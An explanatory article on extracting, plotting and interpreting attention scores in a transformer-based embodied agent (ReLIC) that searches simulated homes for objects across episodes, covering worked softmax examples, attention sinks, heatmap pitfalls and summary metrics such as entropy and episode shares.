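# Inspecting attention heads in embodied agents: which past observations an agent attends to across episodes

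## The agent, its history and the attention operation

An embodied agent is a program that controls a real or simulated body, such as a household robot, and chooses each movement based on sensor data. Many recent agents use a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The transformer takes a sequence as input, which can hold everything the agent has observed so far, including observations from earlier searches of the same building. Each time the agent chooses a movement, components of the network called attention heads assign a number to every past observation. Researchers extract and plot these numbers, for instance on a timeline or a floor plan, to find out which past observations the agent uses.

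### Steps, episodes and trials

A policy is the function that turns what the agent has observed into a probability for each available action. An observation is what the sensors deliver at one moment, and it never covers the whole situation. For example, a robot in a kitchen has one camera view and cannot see the bedroom. A step is one observation followed by one action. An episode is one attempt at one goal, and it ends in success, a stop or a time limit. A trial is a series of episodes in the same environment, during which the agent keeps its history. *ReLIC* (Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) uses episode and trial in this sense, and its agent, also called ReLIC, is the main example from here on.

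Reinforcement learning trains a policy by reward, and an agent usually learns something new by having its network's weights adjusted again. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that instead solve new tasks with fixed weights by taking in more context, such as the record of their own actions and observations. The defining feature of in-context reinforcement learning is that the agent improves over a trial without weight updates.

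Agents carried information across episodes before they used transformers. In 2016 Duan and colleagues introduced RL², which trained a recurrent network across sequences of episodes. The network's hidden state, a fixed-size vector that it rewrites at every step, carried useful information from one episode to the next. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to predict the next action in another algorithm's recorded learning histories; the transformer then improved its own policy in context. ReLIC learned from reward alone, over histories that it generated itself rather than recordings of another algorithm.

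### The object search

The simulated robot is a Fetch, a wheeled machine with a head-mounted camera that captures colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. It must find small household objects in a house it did not see in training. It can drive forward 25 centimetres, turn left or right by 30 degrees, tilt the camera up or down, or stop. Elawady and colleagues scattered objects of 20 types, including apples, bowls, cracker boxes and tuna cans, at random over the furniture. A home layout holds 22 objects on average, sometimes several of one type.

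At the start of each episode, the simulator puts the robot at a random place and gives it a random type of object to find. The episode succeeds if the robot stops within two metres of an object of that type with at least ten pixels of it in view. Otherwise it fails after 500 steps. Later episodes in the same trial keep the layout but change the start and the target.

The objects lie in random places, so general knowledge about homes (bowls are in kitchens) helps little, and an agent that beats its first attempt must get their locations from its history. The robot's position reading measures displacement from the start of the current episode, so the same kitchen counter has different coordinates in every episode. A position stored from episode three is useless in episode nine unless the network can also work out, presumably from the images, how the two starting points relate.

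### From observation to token

At each step, ReLIC encodes the camera image, the robot's position reading and the current goal separately, then joins the resulting vectors into one token, a single vector in the transformer's input sequence. A history of 3,000 steps is therefore a sequence of 3,000 tokens. Each token also gets a marker for its episode and one for its place within the episode.

Each past token contains the goal that held at that time. If the robot passed a bowl while looking for an apple, the token for that step combines an image of the bowl with the goal "apple". Elawady and colleagues do not list reward among the inputs, so the history contains no explicit record that an episode went well. Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2025) later trained agents on the same task in *Memo* and also included the previous action in the input.

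The network has about 4.5 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models. It has four layers with eight attention heads each, and its vectors contain 256 numbers. A separate vision network handles the images. Elawady and colleagues first tuned it to recognise small objects and then froze it.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention head moves information from some tokens to another. It uses learned matrices to compute three vectors from each token, called the query, key and value. When the agent is choosing an action, the head compares the current step's query with the key of every step in the history. The better the match, the more of that step's value the head passes on.

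Stack the queries, keys and values of all steps into matrices Q, K and V, and the whole operation is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d keeps these numbers in a reasonable range. The softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides by the sum, so that the results are positive and add up to one. These results are the attention scores. In a network with several heads d is the width of a single head, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it. If the eight heads of ReLIC split the 256 numbers evenly, as is usual, each works with 32.

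A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that d is 4, that the goal is a bowl, and that the query of the current step is (2, 0, 0, 2). There are three past steps. The camera showed a bowl at step A and a bare corridor at step B, both in an earlier episode, and an apple at step C, in the current one. (A real head would include the current step itself in the sum; the example leaves it out.)

| Past step | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Attention score |
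|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bowl | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| B: corridor | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |
| C: apple | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each one by that sum gives its score. The head then adds 0.665 of A's value, 0.090 of B's and 0.245 of C's, and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix to get its output for the current step.

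The scores always sum to one. If all three dot products had been 100 higher, the scores would have been the same, and if all three had been zero, each step would have received a third even though none of them matched the query. Elawady and colleagues gave ReLIC a learned sink, an extra key and value outside the history, to absorb attention when no step matches.

The shares also shrink as the history grows. If step A is in a context with 4,000 corridor steps like B, its share falls from 0.665 to 0.002. To hold half of the total, its scaled dot product would need to exceed theirs by about 8.3, the natural logarithm of 4,000. Histories in this task do reach thousands of steps, and consecutive camera images are nearly identical because only one small movement separates them. This is why Elawady and colleagues regard learning what to attend to as the hard part of the problem.

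### The mask, the residual stream and the cache

A causal mask prevents a token from drawing on later ones. Before the softmax, the network sets the scaled dot product of every later step to minus infinity. Since e to that power is zero, those steps get a score of zero. A mask can hide other steps in the same way. If it hides everything from earlier episodes in the example, the scores of A and B drop to zero and C's score rises from 0.245 to 1, even though step C itself is unchanged.

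Each layer adds the outputs of its heads to the vector it received. A feedforward block then processes each step's vector separately and adds its result. The running sum is called the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a communication channel between all layers. After the fourth layer of ReLIC, a final linear layer turns the current step's vector into action probabilities.

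Elhage and colleagues show that a head's queries and keys determine where it takes information from, while its values and output matrix determine what information it takes. An attention score therefore shows only where the information comes from. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes attention layers as moving information between positions and feedforward layers as processing it within a position. In an agent like ReLIC, then, anything from an earlier episode that affects the present action must have passed through an attention head. It may have passed through heads in more than one layer, since from the second layer on the vector at a past step can already contain information from the steps before it.

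The causal mask keeps a past step's keys and values unchanged when new steps arrive, so the agent stores them in a key-value cache and computes only those of the newest step, instead of recomputing thousands at every step. In ReLIC, each step adds one key and one value to the cache for each of 32 heads. Gupta and colleagues measured a cache of 546.5 megabytes for a network of this size at the end of a 32,000-step trial. The cache is the agent's memory, but its entries have no labels such as "bowl" or "kitchen".

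Other designs have something like labels. *VTM-Nav* (2026), a different approach to object search across episodes, builds a map of connected rooms and records under each room the evidence of objects, useful viewpoints and approaches that worked. A person can look up what the agent has recorded about a room. ReLIC has no such records, so one has to inspect the network's computations to infer what it retrieves.

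### Do earlier episodes help?

The agent's improvement over a trial shows that it uses past steps. Elawady and colleagues trained ReLIC for 500 million steps and tested it on 10,000 different sequences in unseen houses. It found the target 23% of the time in the first episode of a trial and 43% of the time after 15 episodes.

It also seems to have taken more direct routes. The usual measure is success weighted by path length (SPL), which gives a failed episode zero and a successful one the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path taken. A route twice as long as necessary scores 0.5. ReLIC's average SPL rose from 0.07 to 0.188, partly because more searches succeeded. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average score of the successful searches alone, which rose from about 0.30 to about 0.44. This comparison is rough, because the mix of easy and hard targets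 among the successes may also have changed.

The most important comparison is with an agent trained without inter-episode attention, which is attention from the current step to steps of earlier episodes. This agent had the same network, settings and training scheme as ReLIC, but its mask hid all steps outside the current episode. Its success rate started at around 20%, close to ReLIC's, as expected, since the first episode has no earlier one to attend to. It stayed there for the whole trial, and the gap between the two agents opened only as history built up.

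Elawady and colleagues also trained a transformer on single episodes, and it ended at 22%. They trained two agents with compressed recurrent memories, RL² and Transformer-XL, which keeps a memory of constant size. Both began at about 10% and did not improve within a trial, and RL² got worse over the episodes. Keeping some memory across episodes is evidently not enough for an agent to improve within a trial.

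An agent needs enough training before it can attend to earlier episodes. After 52 million and after 157 million training steps, ReLIC's success rate was still flat across the episodes of a trial. Between 262 and 367 million steps, success in the first episode rose by 2 percentage points, while success after 15 episodes rose by 10. The network learned to search before it learned to use its history. Anyone who inspects the heads of an early checkpoint may therefore be looking at an agent that cannot yet use earlier episodes.

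Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison a year later with new training data. They used 11,100 object arrangements instead of 333, and put fewer objects in each house so that guessing would succeed less often. They again trained one transformer with its full history and one whose mask hid earlier episodes, and the masked one did significantly worse over trials of 32,000 steps. They treat its performance as a lower baseline, the level to expect from an agent that does no in-context learning. So the basic result does not depend on one training set, although both groups used the same recipe and the same twelve test houses.

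In their experiments, the full-history agent improved for about 10,000 steps, roughly two and a half times the length it had trained on, and then declined. Their own agent, which replaces stretches of history with a few learned summary tokens, beat it by 7.5% on success and 2.5% on SPL while keeping an eighth as many tokens. A longer history is therefore not always better, and much of what the full-history agent stores is apparently unnecessary.

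### What the success curves leave open

A success curve that rises over a trial could result from quite different uses of the past. Suppose the goal is a tuna can. The network might use a step when the can happened to be in view, or the last steps of an earlier episode in which the can was the target and the robot reached it. It might use steps that show how the rooms connect, which would shorten any search. It might also use steps from rooms where the robot found no can, to avoid searching them again.

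In further tests, Elawady and colleagues named the same target type 19 times in a row. Success improved for every type, though strawberries and tuna cans stayed difficult. An agent that only repeated routes that had once led to the goal could produce this result. But the agent could also reliably find a type that first became the target late in a trial, after many episodes with other goals. Repeating old routes cannot explain this, so the agent must be using something from those earlier episodes. The success rates do not show whether it uses a sighting of the object or knowledge of the floor plan.

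In another experiment, Elawady and colleagues replaced the agent's own history with recordings of a program that takes the shortest path to random objects, then gave ReLIC a new target. With 16 recordings, ReLIC succeeded 5% more often than with 16 of its own episodes, although its training included no demonstrations. It also did better with more recordings, which Elawady and colleagues note cover more of the house. The advantage over its own episodes may instead come from the recordings' success rate of about 80%, well above that of the agent's own searches.

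Comparing ReLIC with the masked agent does not identify which past steps a trained ReLIC needs to turn left in a given hallway. The code released with *ReLIC* has a separate training configuration for the agent without inter-episode attention, so the two are different networks trained under different conditions. The gap in their performance measures how much access to earlier episodes helps over a whole course of training.

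The attention heads are the obvious place to look for information about single decisions. Everything from earlier episodes has to pass through them, and the network already computes their scores. At every movement it produces 32 sets of scores, each with one score for every step the robot has taken since the trial began.

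## Extracting and drawing attention over a trajectory

Transformer software normally discards the attention scores as soon as it has used them. Many implementations use fast attention kernels, GPU routines such as FlashAttention that compute the softmax block by block, multiply each block by the matching values and return only the final output. Some implementations stop with an error when a user requests the scores. Researchers therefore have to recompute the scores.

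The instructions Elawady and colleagues released with ReLIC's code cover training the agent, evaluating it and plotting its success rate over a trial, but include no script or setting for attention maps. Anyone who wants the maps has to write the extraction code, which works in much the same way for any transformer policy.

### Replaying a recorded trial

1. Run the agent once and record every step: the camera image, position reading, goal, episode number and action probabilities. The images of a 2,455-step trial take about 483 MB uncompressed.
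2. Feed the recording through the network again, with the same weights and with dropout (the random disabling of parts of the network during training) switched off. Because of the causal mask, one pass over the whole trial gives each step the scores it had when the agent acted. Rerunning the simulator would not work, because the agent draws its actions at random from its action probabilities, and one different turn changes everything the camera sees afterwards.
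3. Capture the queries, keys and values in each layer. In PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, a hook does this: a function that runs whenever a chosen part of the network runs. ReLIC encodes the episode number by rotating the queries and keys, so the hook has to collect them after the rotation.
4. Compute the softmax for each head, with the sink's key among the keys and the same mask as in the original run, including any limit on how far back the agent could attend.
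5. Check the result. The recomputed scores times the values should match the head's output up to rounding error, and the replay should reproduce the recorded action probabilities.

The sink is easy to forget because the scores sum to one even without it. In the earlier example with a bowl, a corridor and an apple, if the sink's scaled dot product is 3, the bowl step gets 0.237 and the sink gets 0.644. Without the sink, the bowl step appears to get 0.665, almost three times its actual score.

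Attention scores also depend on the checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. Gupta and colleagues note that cached keys and values go stale when training updates the network, because the new weights would encode the same past differently. For the same reason, replaying a recording through a later checkpoint gives different scores. Replaying one trial through a series of checkpoints could therefore show which heads changed when ReLIC began to use its history.

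### Maps, single rows and memory

A map of n steps has n² scores, each normally taking four bytes, so memory grows with the square of the trial's length. The table uses 2,455 steps, the length of the trial on which Elawady and colleagues inspected ReLIC's heads, and 64,000 steps, their longest context. The last line assumes that each head works with 32 numbers.

| What to store | 2,455 steps | 64,000 steps |
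|---|---|---|
| Full map, one head | 24 MB | 16 GB |
| Full maps, 32 heads | 771 MB | 524 GB |
| Row of the current step, one head | 10 KB | 256 KB |
| Rows of the current step, 32 heads | 314 KB | 8 MB |
| All queries and keys, 32 heads | 20 MB | 524 MB |

The causal mask makes nearly half of each map zero, so a program that skips the zeros needs about half the memory. That saving is still not enough for the longer trial.

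Full maps make sense for studying how a head behaves over a whole trial of a few thousand steps. For a single decision, the current step's row is enough. An agent with a key-value cache computes that row as it acts, so a researcher can also save it during a live run.

Storing the queries and keys is a good compromise for long trials. At 64,000 steps, they take a thousandth of the space of the full maps, and a program can recompute any row from them on demand. Recomputing a row takes 64,000 dot products of 32-number vectors, which is trivial.

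### Heatmaps with episode boundaries

In an attention heatmap, each row is a querying step, each column is a past step, and the colour shows the score. The half above the diagonal is empty because of the causal mask. Drawing horizontal and vertical lines at every episode boundary divides the map into blocks. The blocks on the diagonal show attention within an episode, and the blocks below them show attention to earlier episodes. The blocks vary a lot in size. The 2,455-step trial has 19 episodes averaging about 129 steps, but a failed search lasts 500.

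A vertical stripe means that many later steps attend to the same past step. A bright band along the diagonal means that the head mostly attends to the last few steps. Elawady and colleagues found four patterns in ReLIC's heads by inspecting attention maps like these.

On a plot 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel has to cover 64 columns of the attention map for a 64,000-step trial. If the plotting software averages those columns, a lone score of 0.5 fades to 0.008. If it draws only one column in 64, it will usually miss the score. Drawing the largest score in each pixel preserves it but makes isolated spikes look more common than they are.

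In some agents, each step takes up several columns of the attention map. A Decision Transformer, which learns from recorded trajectories, receives three tokens per step: the reward still to come, the state and the action. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (Moodley, Thambi and colleagues, 2024) splits the action further for agents that make several choices at once. In its Deadly Corridor task, from a first-person shooter, the agent chooses whether to turn, move, strafe and attack at every step. This produces six tokens per step, so the map has 36 times as many cells as it would with one token per step.

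Summing the columns that belong to the same step gives one column per step, in time order. The researcher should select the state-token rows, because the network predicts actions there. Moodley and colleagues argue that separate action tokens make individual actions easier to interpret. But each of their action tokens also contains the preceding state, so a high score on "attack" may reflect what the agent saw more than what it did.

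Gupta and colleagues use 32 summary tokens for each segment of 256 steps, which shortens the rows but makes the columns harder to interpret. The network computes each summary token from its segment and all earlier summaries, so a high score on one cannot be traced to a particular observation. Since segments have a fixed length and episodes do not, a summary token may also cover more than one episode.

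### Single rows, lines and interactive viewers

To understand one decision, a researcher can plot its row as a curve, with past steps on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical axis. Stacking the curves for several heads above one timeline shows whether they attend to the same moments. The head may attend to quite different steps one movement later, so plotting ten consecutive rows is an easy way to check whether the decision is typical.

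The researcher can also list the steps and draw a line from the querying step to each past step, with darker lines for higher scores. Connections are easier to follow this way than in a large heatmap. This works for a few dozen lines, but a map of 2,455 steps contains about three million pairs, so the researcher has to leave out almost all of them. The lines can also run across a floor plan of the house instead of a timeline.

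Interactive viewers let the user switch between heads and select individual tokens. Two common ones are BertViz, which draws lines between two columns of tokens, and CircuitsViz, which draws small heatmaps. Both are designed for language models and label tokens with text, so for an agent the researcher has to supply a label for each step, such as "episode 3, step 41, goal: bowl". They work better for a short stretch of a trial than a whole one, because browsers have trouble drawing thousands of tokens.

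### The green beacon and the 0.2 cut-off

*Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Esslinger, Platt and Amato, 2022) contains an early drawing of this kind for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent was a small transformer, with two layers of eight heads each, trained on gridworlds, which are simple games on a grid of cells. In one of them, the agent sees only the six cells in front of it and has to find a coloured beacon, then go to the flag of the same colour. The network could attend to the last 50 steps, all from the current episode.

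The drawing lists the observations from top to bottom and shows each one's attention as a row of bars. Once the agent has seen a green beacon, all later observations attend strongly to that step, including the one in which the green flag comes into view. In another run, the agent can see only a green flag but needs the blue one. It attends to the step with the blue beacon and to its first observation, which showed the relative positions of the two flags. It then moves backwards towards the blue flag.

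Esslinger and colleagues removed all scores below 0.2 from the beacon drawing to keep it legible. Because each row sums to one, at most five bars per row can remain. An early row with five observations or fewer always keeps at least one bar, since five scores below 0.2 cannot add up to one. A row with 50 observations keeps a bar only if a single observation receives at least a fifth of the attention, so the beacon's bar in the late rows is good evidence of concentrated attention. But up to four fifths of the attention in such a row may be missing from the drawing. Esslinger and colleagues also do not state which layer or head they drew, or whether they averaged several.

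The same 0.2 cut-off would be useless for ReLIC. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 2,455 steps, each step gets 0.0004 and the drawing is blank. The drawing is also blank if the head puts all its attention on the sink. A head with a clear target could be missing from the drawing too. If the robot looked at a bowl for 20 steps and each step gets 0.03, the bowl receives 60% of the attention, but every step is far below the cut-off.

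A better rule for long histories is to keep the smallest set of steps that together hold, say, 90% of the attention, and to print the number of steps kept. Another is to set the cut-off at a multiple of the even share, such as ten times 1/n. The caption should give the rule, because readers can't interpret an empty region of the drawing without it.

### Colour scales

A colour scale can hide scores just as a threshold does. Language models often give the first few tokens a lot of attention, as the MIT HAN Lab's plots of Llama-2 show across several layers. Suppose one of these tokens gets a score of 0.9 and a heatmap uses 256 evenly spaced colours from 0 to 0.9. Each colour then covers a range of about 0.0035, so all scores near 0.0004 get the same darkest colour and any pattern among them is hidden.

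Drawing the sink in a separate strip with its own scale helps, but the remaining scores should keep their original size. If a head puts 0.98 of its attention on the sink and 0.02 on the history, rescaling the history to sum to one will make the head look as active as one that relies on the history all the time.

A logarithmic scale makes low scores visible but also makes large differences look small. On a scale from 0.0001 to 1, a score of 0.01 sits halfway up and a score of 0.1 sits three quarters of the way up.

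The growing history also distorts the map. A head that always spreads its attention evenly gives each step 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.0004 after 2,455, so its attention seems to fade from the top of the map to the bottom. Multiplying each row by its number of steps corrects this, so that a value of 1 means an even share anywhere on the map.

### What averaging destroys

With 32 heads there are 32 maps to inspect, and averaging them leaves only one. Course notes from the training company KodeKloud describe averaging the heads in a language model's last layer and drawing a single heatmap. PyTorch's standard attention layer also averages over the heads by default when it returns scores.

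Here are two made-up networks with three heads each, and the scores that each head gives to three past steps.

| | A: bowl | B: corridor | C: apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, head 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Network 1, head 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Network 1, head 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| **Network 1, average** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Network 2, every head | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **Network 2, average** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

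The two networks have the same attention averaged over heads, even though each head in network 1 concentrates on one step and every head in network 2 attends equally to all steps. In a layer with eight heads, a head that gives the bowl a weight of 0.80 adds only 0.10 to the average, so a cut-off of 0.2 would remove the bowl if the other seven heads gave it no weight. Taking the maximum over the heads would preserve the 0.80 but would not show which head it came from.

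Averaging over layers causes a different problem because it can miss indirect connections between steps. Suppose that step 900 attends to step 300 with a score of 0.7 in layer 1, and the current step attends to step 900 with a score of 0.8 in layer 2. Information from step 300 can then reach the current step through step 900. But if the current step does not attend to step 300 directly, averaging its attention rows from the two layers gives step 300 a score of zero. The product of the two scores, 0.56, roughly measures the indirect connection, but it leaves out the size of the vectors that the heads move.

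### Summary numbers

A few numbers per row make it possible to compare many heads and many steps without merging their maps. Let aᵢ be the score of past step i and s the score of the sink, so that s and all the aᵢ add up to one. The share of an episode e is the sum of its scores:

S(e) = Σ aᵢ, over all steps i in episode e

The sum of S(e) over all earlier episodes is the total inter-episode attention. Long episodes collect a larger share because they have more steps, so S(e) needs to be compared with the episode's share of the history, nₑ/n, where nₑ is its number of steps. For example, if two episodes in the 2,455-step trial have 400 and 20 steps and each receives 10% of the attention, the longer one gets about 0.6 times its share of the history and the shorter one about 12 times.

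Entropy measures how widely the attention is spread. To keep the sink out of it, first divide each score by the total that goes to the history, then compute

pᵢ = aᵢ/(1 − s)

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

N = e^H

N is the effective number of steps the head attends to. It is 1 when all the attention on the history goes to one step, and n when that attention is spread evenly over all n steps. For the bowl, corridor and apple scores of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245, H is 0.83 and N is 2.3. The sink's score s belongs next to N in any table, because a head that puts 99% of its attention on the sink can still have an N of 1. If s is exactly 1, N is undefined.

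Entropy is sensitive to attention spread thinly over many steps. If one step gets half of the attention and the other 2,454 share the rest evenly, N is about 99. For the same row, 1/Σpᵢ² is 4, because squaring makes the tiny scores negligible. Reporting both is easy, and a large gap between them suggests one strong peak on a broad background. Both measures count steps, so 20 near-identical images of one bowl count as 20.

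Computing these numbers for each head before averaging is important because the average may not describe any of the heads. Each head of network 1 has an N of about 1.5, but the averaged row has an N of 3.

A program can also compute each head's attention shares while the agent runs and then discard the full attention row. Storing three shares per head and step (sink, current episode and earlier episodes) takes 25 MB for a 64,000-step trial, compared with 524 GB for the full maps. A plot of these shares over the trial shows when a head begins to attend to earlier episodes. The researcher can then recompute the full rows around that step from the stored queries and keys.

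## Patterns found in the heads of a multi-episode agent

Elawady and colleagues inspected the heads of one trained ReLIC policy on the 2,455-step trial in a house new to the agent. They drew attention maps for a sequence of 1,024 steps, about eight episodes at this trial's average length, and named four patterns they saw in the heads.

The four patterns were found by eye. The paper shows one example of each but does not count the heads that follow it, although a count would only need a table of 32 rows. It also does not state which layers the examples come from or whether some heads fit none of the patterns. The inspection therefore shows that each pattern occurs in this network on this trial, but not how common it is or whether a second training run would produce the same four.

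### The four patterns and a test for each

A head with intra-episode attention attends only to the current episode. A head with inter-episode attention also gives high scores to steps from earlier episodes. A head with episode-invariant attention keeps attending to the same steps when one episode ends and the next begins. A head with zero attention puts all its attention on the sink and none on the history.

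A researcher can test these descriptions on single rows of the map. The table uses the sink's score s, the number of steps in the history n, and the effective number of steps a head attends to, N. The thresholds are arbitrary starting points, so any count of heads should be reported with the thresholds used.

| Pattern | On the attention map | Test for a row late in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Blank except for the sink | s is at least 0.95 |
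| Intra-episode | Colour only in the blocks on the diagonal | At least 90% of the attention on the history goes to the current episode, even just after a boundary |
| Inter-episode | Colour in the blocks below the diagonal | At least half of the attention on the history goes to earlier episodes, N is below n/10, and the favoured steps change between episodes |
| Episode-invariant | Vertical stripes that cross episode boundaries | As for inter-episode, but the favoured steps stay the same |

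The zero test has to come first, because a head that puts 99% of its attention on the sink can still spread the remaining 1% in any pattern.

Late in the 2,455-step trial, an average episode of 129 steps makes up about 5% of the history, so a head that gives the current episode 90% of its attention gives it 17 times an even share. Some heads may attend mostly to recent steps regardless of episode, and the rows just after an episode boundary help distinguish them from intra-episode heads. If a head always attends evenly to the last 30 steps, its map looks almost the same as an intra-episode map. But ten steps into a new episode, two thirds of its attention still falls on the end of the previous one, whereas an intra-episode head has already stopped attending to it.

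The inter-episode test includes N because a head that spreads its attention evenly puts about 95% of it on earlier episodes without retrieving anything in particular. Elawady and colleagues use a looser description that covers any head giving high scores to the history without being limited to the current episode, which could include a head with very diffuse attention.

To check whether the favoured steps stay the same, take two episodes with different goals and average the head's rows within each. Keep only the steps that came before both episodes, and rescale the two averages, p and p′, so that each sums to one. Their overlap is

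O = Σ min(pᵢ, p′ᵢ)

The overlap between two averages is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no step in common. For example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) overlap by 0.9, while (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) overlap by 0.4. A head with an overlap above 0.8 could count as episode-invariant. The episodes need to have different goals, because a head that attends to the target would attend to the same steps whenever the goal repeated.

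A head can also change its pattern during a trial, so it is better to run the tests on every row and report percentages, such as "inter-episode in 80% of rows, zero in 20%", than to give the head a single label.

### What the sink does

A head without a sink has to attend to the history even when no step in it is useful. Elawady and colleagues argue that this is especially harmful when the agent has to explore. Early in a trial, the history contains little useful information, and attention forced onto it adds noise to the head's output. They compare three ways to let a head put its attention elsewhere. In the formulas, xᵢ is the logit of step i, its scaled dot product before the softmax.

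Softmax-One, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023, adds 1 to the denominator:

aᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

Since exp(0) is 1, this has the same effect as an extra step whose key and value are both zero. The scores on the real steps can now add up to much less than one.

Sink tokens, from Xiao and colleagues (2023), are learned vectors placed before the first step of the input:

E = [E_sink, E_history]

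They pass through the whole network like any other token, and every layer computes a key and a value from them.

Sink-KV, the method in ReLIC, skips the token and learns a key and a value for each layer directly:

K = [K_sink, K_history], V = [V_sink, V_history]

The head then computes attention as usual. Sink-KV adds only 0.046% to the number of parameters. If K_sink and V_sink are both zero, it is identical to Softmax-One. For the object search, Elawady and colleagues used a learned key and a value fixed at zero, so a head with all its attention on the sink outputs zeros and adds nothing to the residual stream. With a learned value, the same head would add a constant vector at every step.

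Suppose three past steps each have a logit of 0 and the sink has a logit of 5. Their exponentials are 1, 1, 1 and 148.4, which sum to 151.4.

| | Score of each past step | Score of the sink |
|---|---|---|
| No sink | 0.333 | none |
| Softmax-One | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Sink-KV, sink logit 5 | 0.007 | 0.980 |

Softmax-One can also bring the scores down to 0.007, but only if the head gives every past step a logit of −5.

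A sink's share of the attention also depends on the length of the history. With 2,455 other steps at a logit of 0, a sink with a logit of 5 gets less than 6% of the attention. It would need a logit of about 11.7 to keep its 98%.

This complicates an observation in the ReLIC paper. Elawady and colleagues show a head that puts all of its attention on the sink during the first episode and moves it to the history in later ones. The head may be retrieving information from earlier episodes, which don't exist during the first. But a growing history also moves attention away from the sink. If the sink's logit is 9 and every step's is 0, the sink holds 98% of the attention after 129 steps and 77% after 2,455, although the head matches nothing better than before. The two explanations predict different attention curves. A head that retrieves from earlier episodes should start attending to the history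 soon after the first boundary, even if the first episode lasted only 20 steps, whereas growth alone produces a gradual change unrelated to the boundaries.

### Training with and without a sink

Elawady and colleagues trained agents with different sinks in ReplicaCAD, which has smaller simulated homes and higher success rates overall. With Sink-KV, the agent reached a 90% success rate after 200 million steps, and Softmax-One performed about as well. Without a sink, the agent was below 40% at that point and reached 64% after 300 million steps. With sink tokens, training was unstable, and the success rate was 40% after 200 million steps and 80% after 300 million.

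Softmax-One matched Sink-KV even though it has no learned parameters. Versions of Sink-KV with only a learned key or only a learned value also performed about equally well. The benefit apparently comes from the option of not attending to the history, and the sink's exact key and value matter little. Sink tokens performed worse, which is harder to explain. The causal mask prevents a sink token from depending on the history, so Sink-KV can learn the same keys and values that a sink token would produce. The difference probably comes from how easily the networks train.

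The agent without a sink was still improving between 200 and 300 million steps, so these curves show slower learning rather than permanent failure. Sink-KV's advantage also varied by task: it appeared in Miniworld, where the agent sees rendered 3D images, but was much smaller in Darkroom, a simple gridworld.

Similar mechanisms now exist outside robotics. According to the MIT HAN Lab, which produced the work on sink tokens, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B has one learned parameter per head that lets the head attend to no token.

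The code released by Elawady and colleagues includes a training configuration for each type of sink and one for no sink. Someone could therefore train agents with and without a sink and compare their attention maps to see where the zero-attention heads attend when there is no sink.

### Sinks inside the history

Language models without a dedicated attention sink often use an ordinary token as one, usually the first. A stripe that stays the same across episodes in an agent's attention map could have the same cause. If so, the step under the stripe may take up surplus attention and hold nothing the agent needs.

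*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) surveys how people use, explain and reduce attention sinks. One explanation is that softmax causes them by making attention scores add up to one. When researchers replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, which doesn't have this constraint, no sinks formed in language models of up to one billion parameters. In models with softmax, sinks appeared only after effective training on enough data, and their position depended on the data and the training objective. So a sink in an agent's history may not be in the first column.

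Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), traced the sink at the first position of GPT-2-style models to three interacting parts: a learned bias added to every query, the first feedforward layer's transformation of the position encoding, and the structure of the matrix that computes the keys. But models that lack any one of these parts still develop sinks. This suggests that ReLIC can develop sinks even though it does not have GPT-2's position encoding.

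*What Are You Sinking?* (2025) instead proposes that sinks act as reference points that keep the network's internal coordinate system stable. They emerge in the earliest stages of training. If the proposal is right, a sink step could matter to the agent's decisions even though it holds no information about the house.

A simple check is to replace the image at the suspicious step with a bare wall and replay the trial. If the step was attracting attention because a bowl was in view, its attention score should fall, so an unchanged score means the image was not the reason.

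### Position habits and content matches

A head may attend to a step because of what the camera showed or because of the step's position in the sequence. Which position-based patterns are possible depends on how the network encodes position.

ReLIC encodes the episode number with rotary position encoding, which turns pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the episode number. For one such pair, the dot product after the rotation is

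|q| |k| cos(φ + θ(e_q − e_k))

where φ is the original angle between them, θ is the angle per episode, and e_q and e_k are the episode numbers of the query and the key. Only the difference between the episode numbers matters. Suppose that q and k are identical vectors of length 1, and θ is 30 degrees. Their dot product is 1 within the same episode, 0.87 one episode back and 0 three episodes back. Other pairs normally turn so slowly that they barely change over a trial.

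A head can therefore use the fast pairs to favour the current episode, which would produce the intra-episode pattern. It can also use the slow pairs to give a step nearly the same score from any later episode, as the episode-invariant pattern requires. But the rotation does not give a head the absolute number of an episode, so a stripe that stays in the first episode for a whole trial must have another cause. That cause may be the image or the step's position at the start of the trial. The first step can attend only to itself and the sink, so from the second layer on its vector may differ from all others.

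All steps of an episode have the same rotation, so the rotation cannot show their order. Elawady and colleagues instead use a learned marker for each step's place within the episode. This makes another pattern possible, in which a head attends to the first step of every episode, whatever the room looks like.

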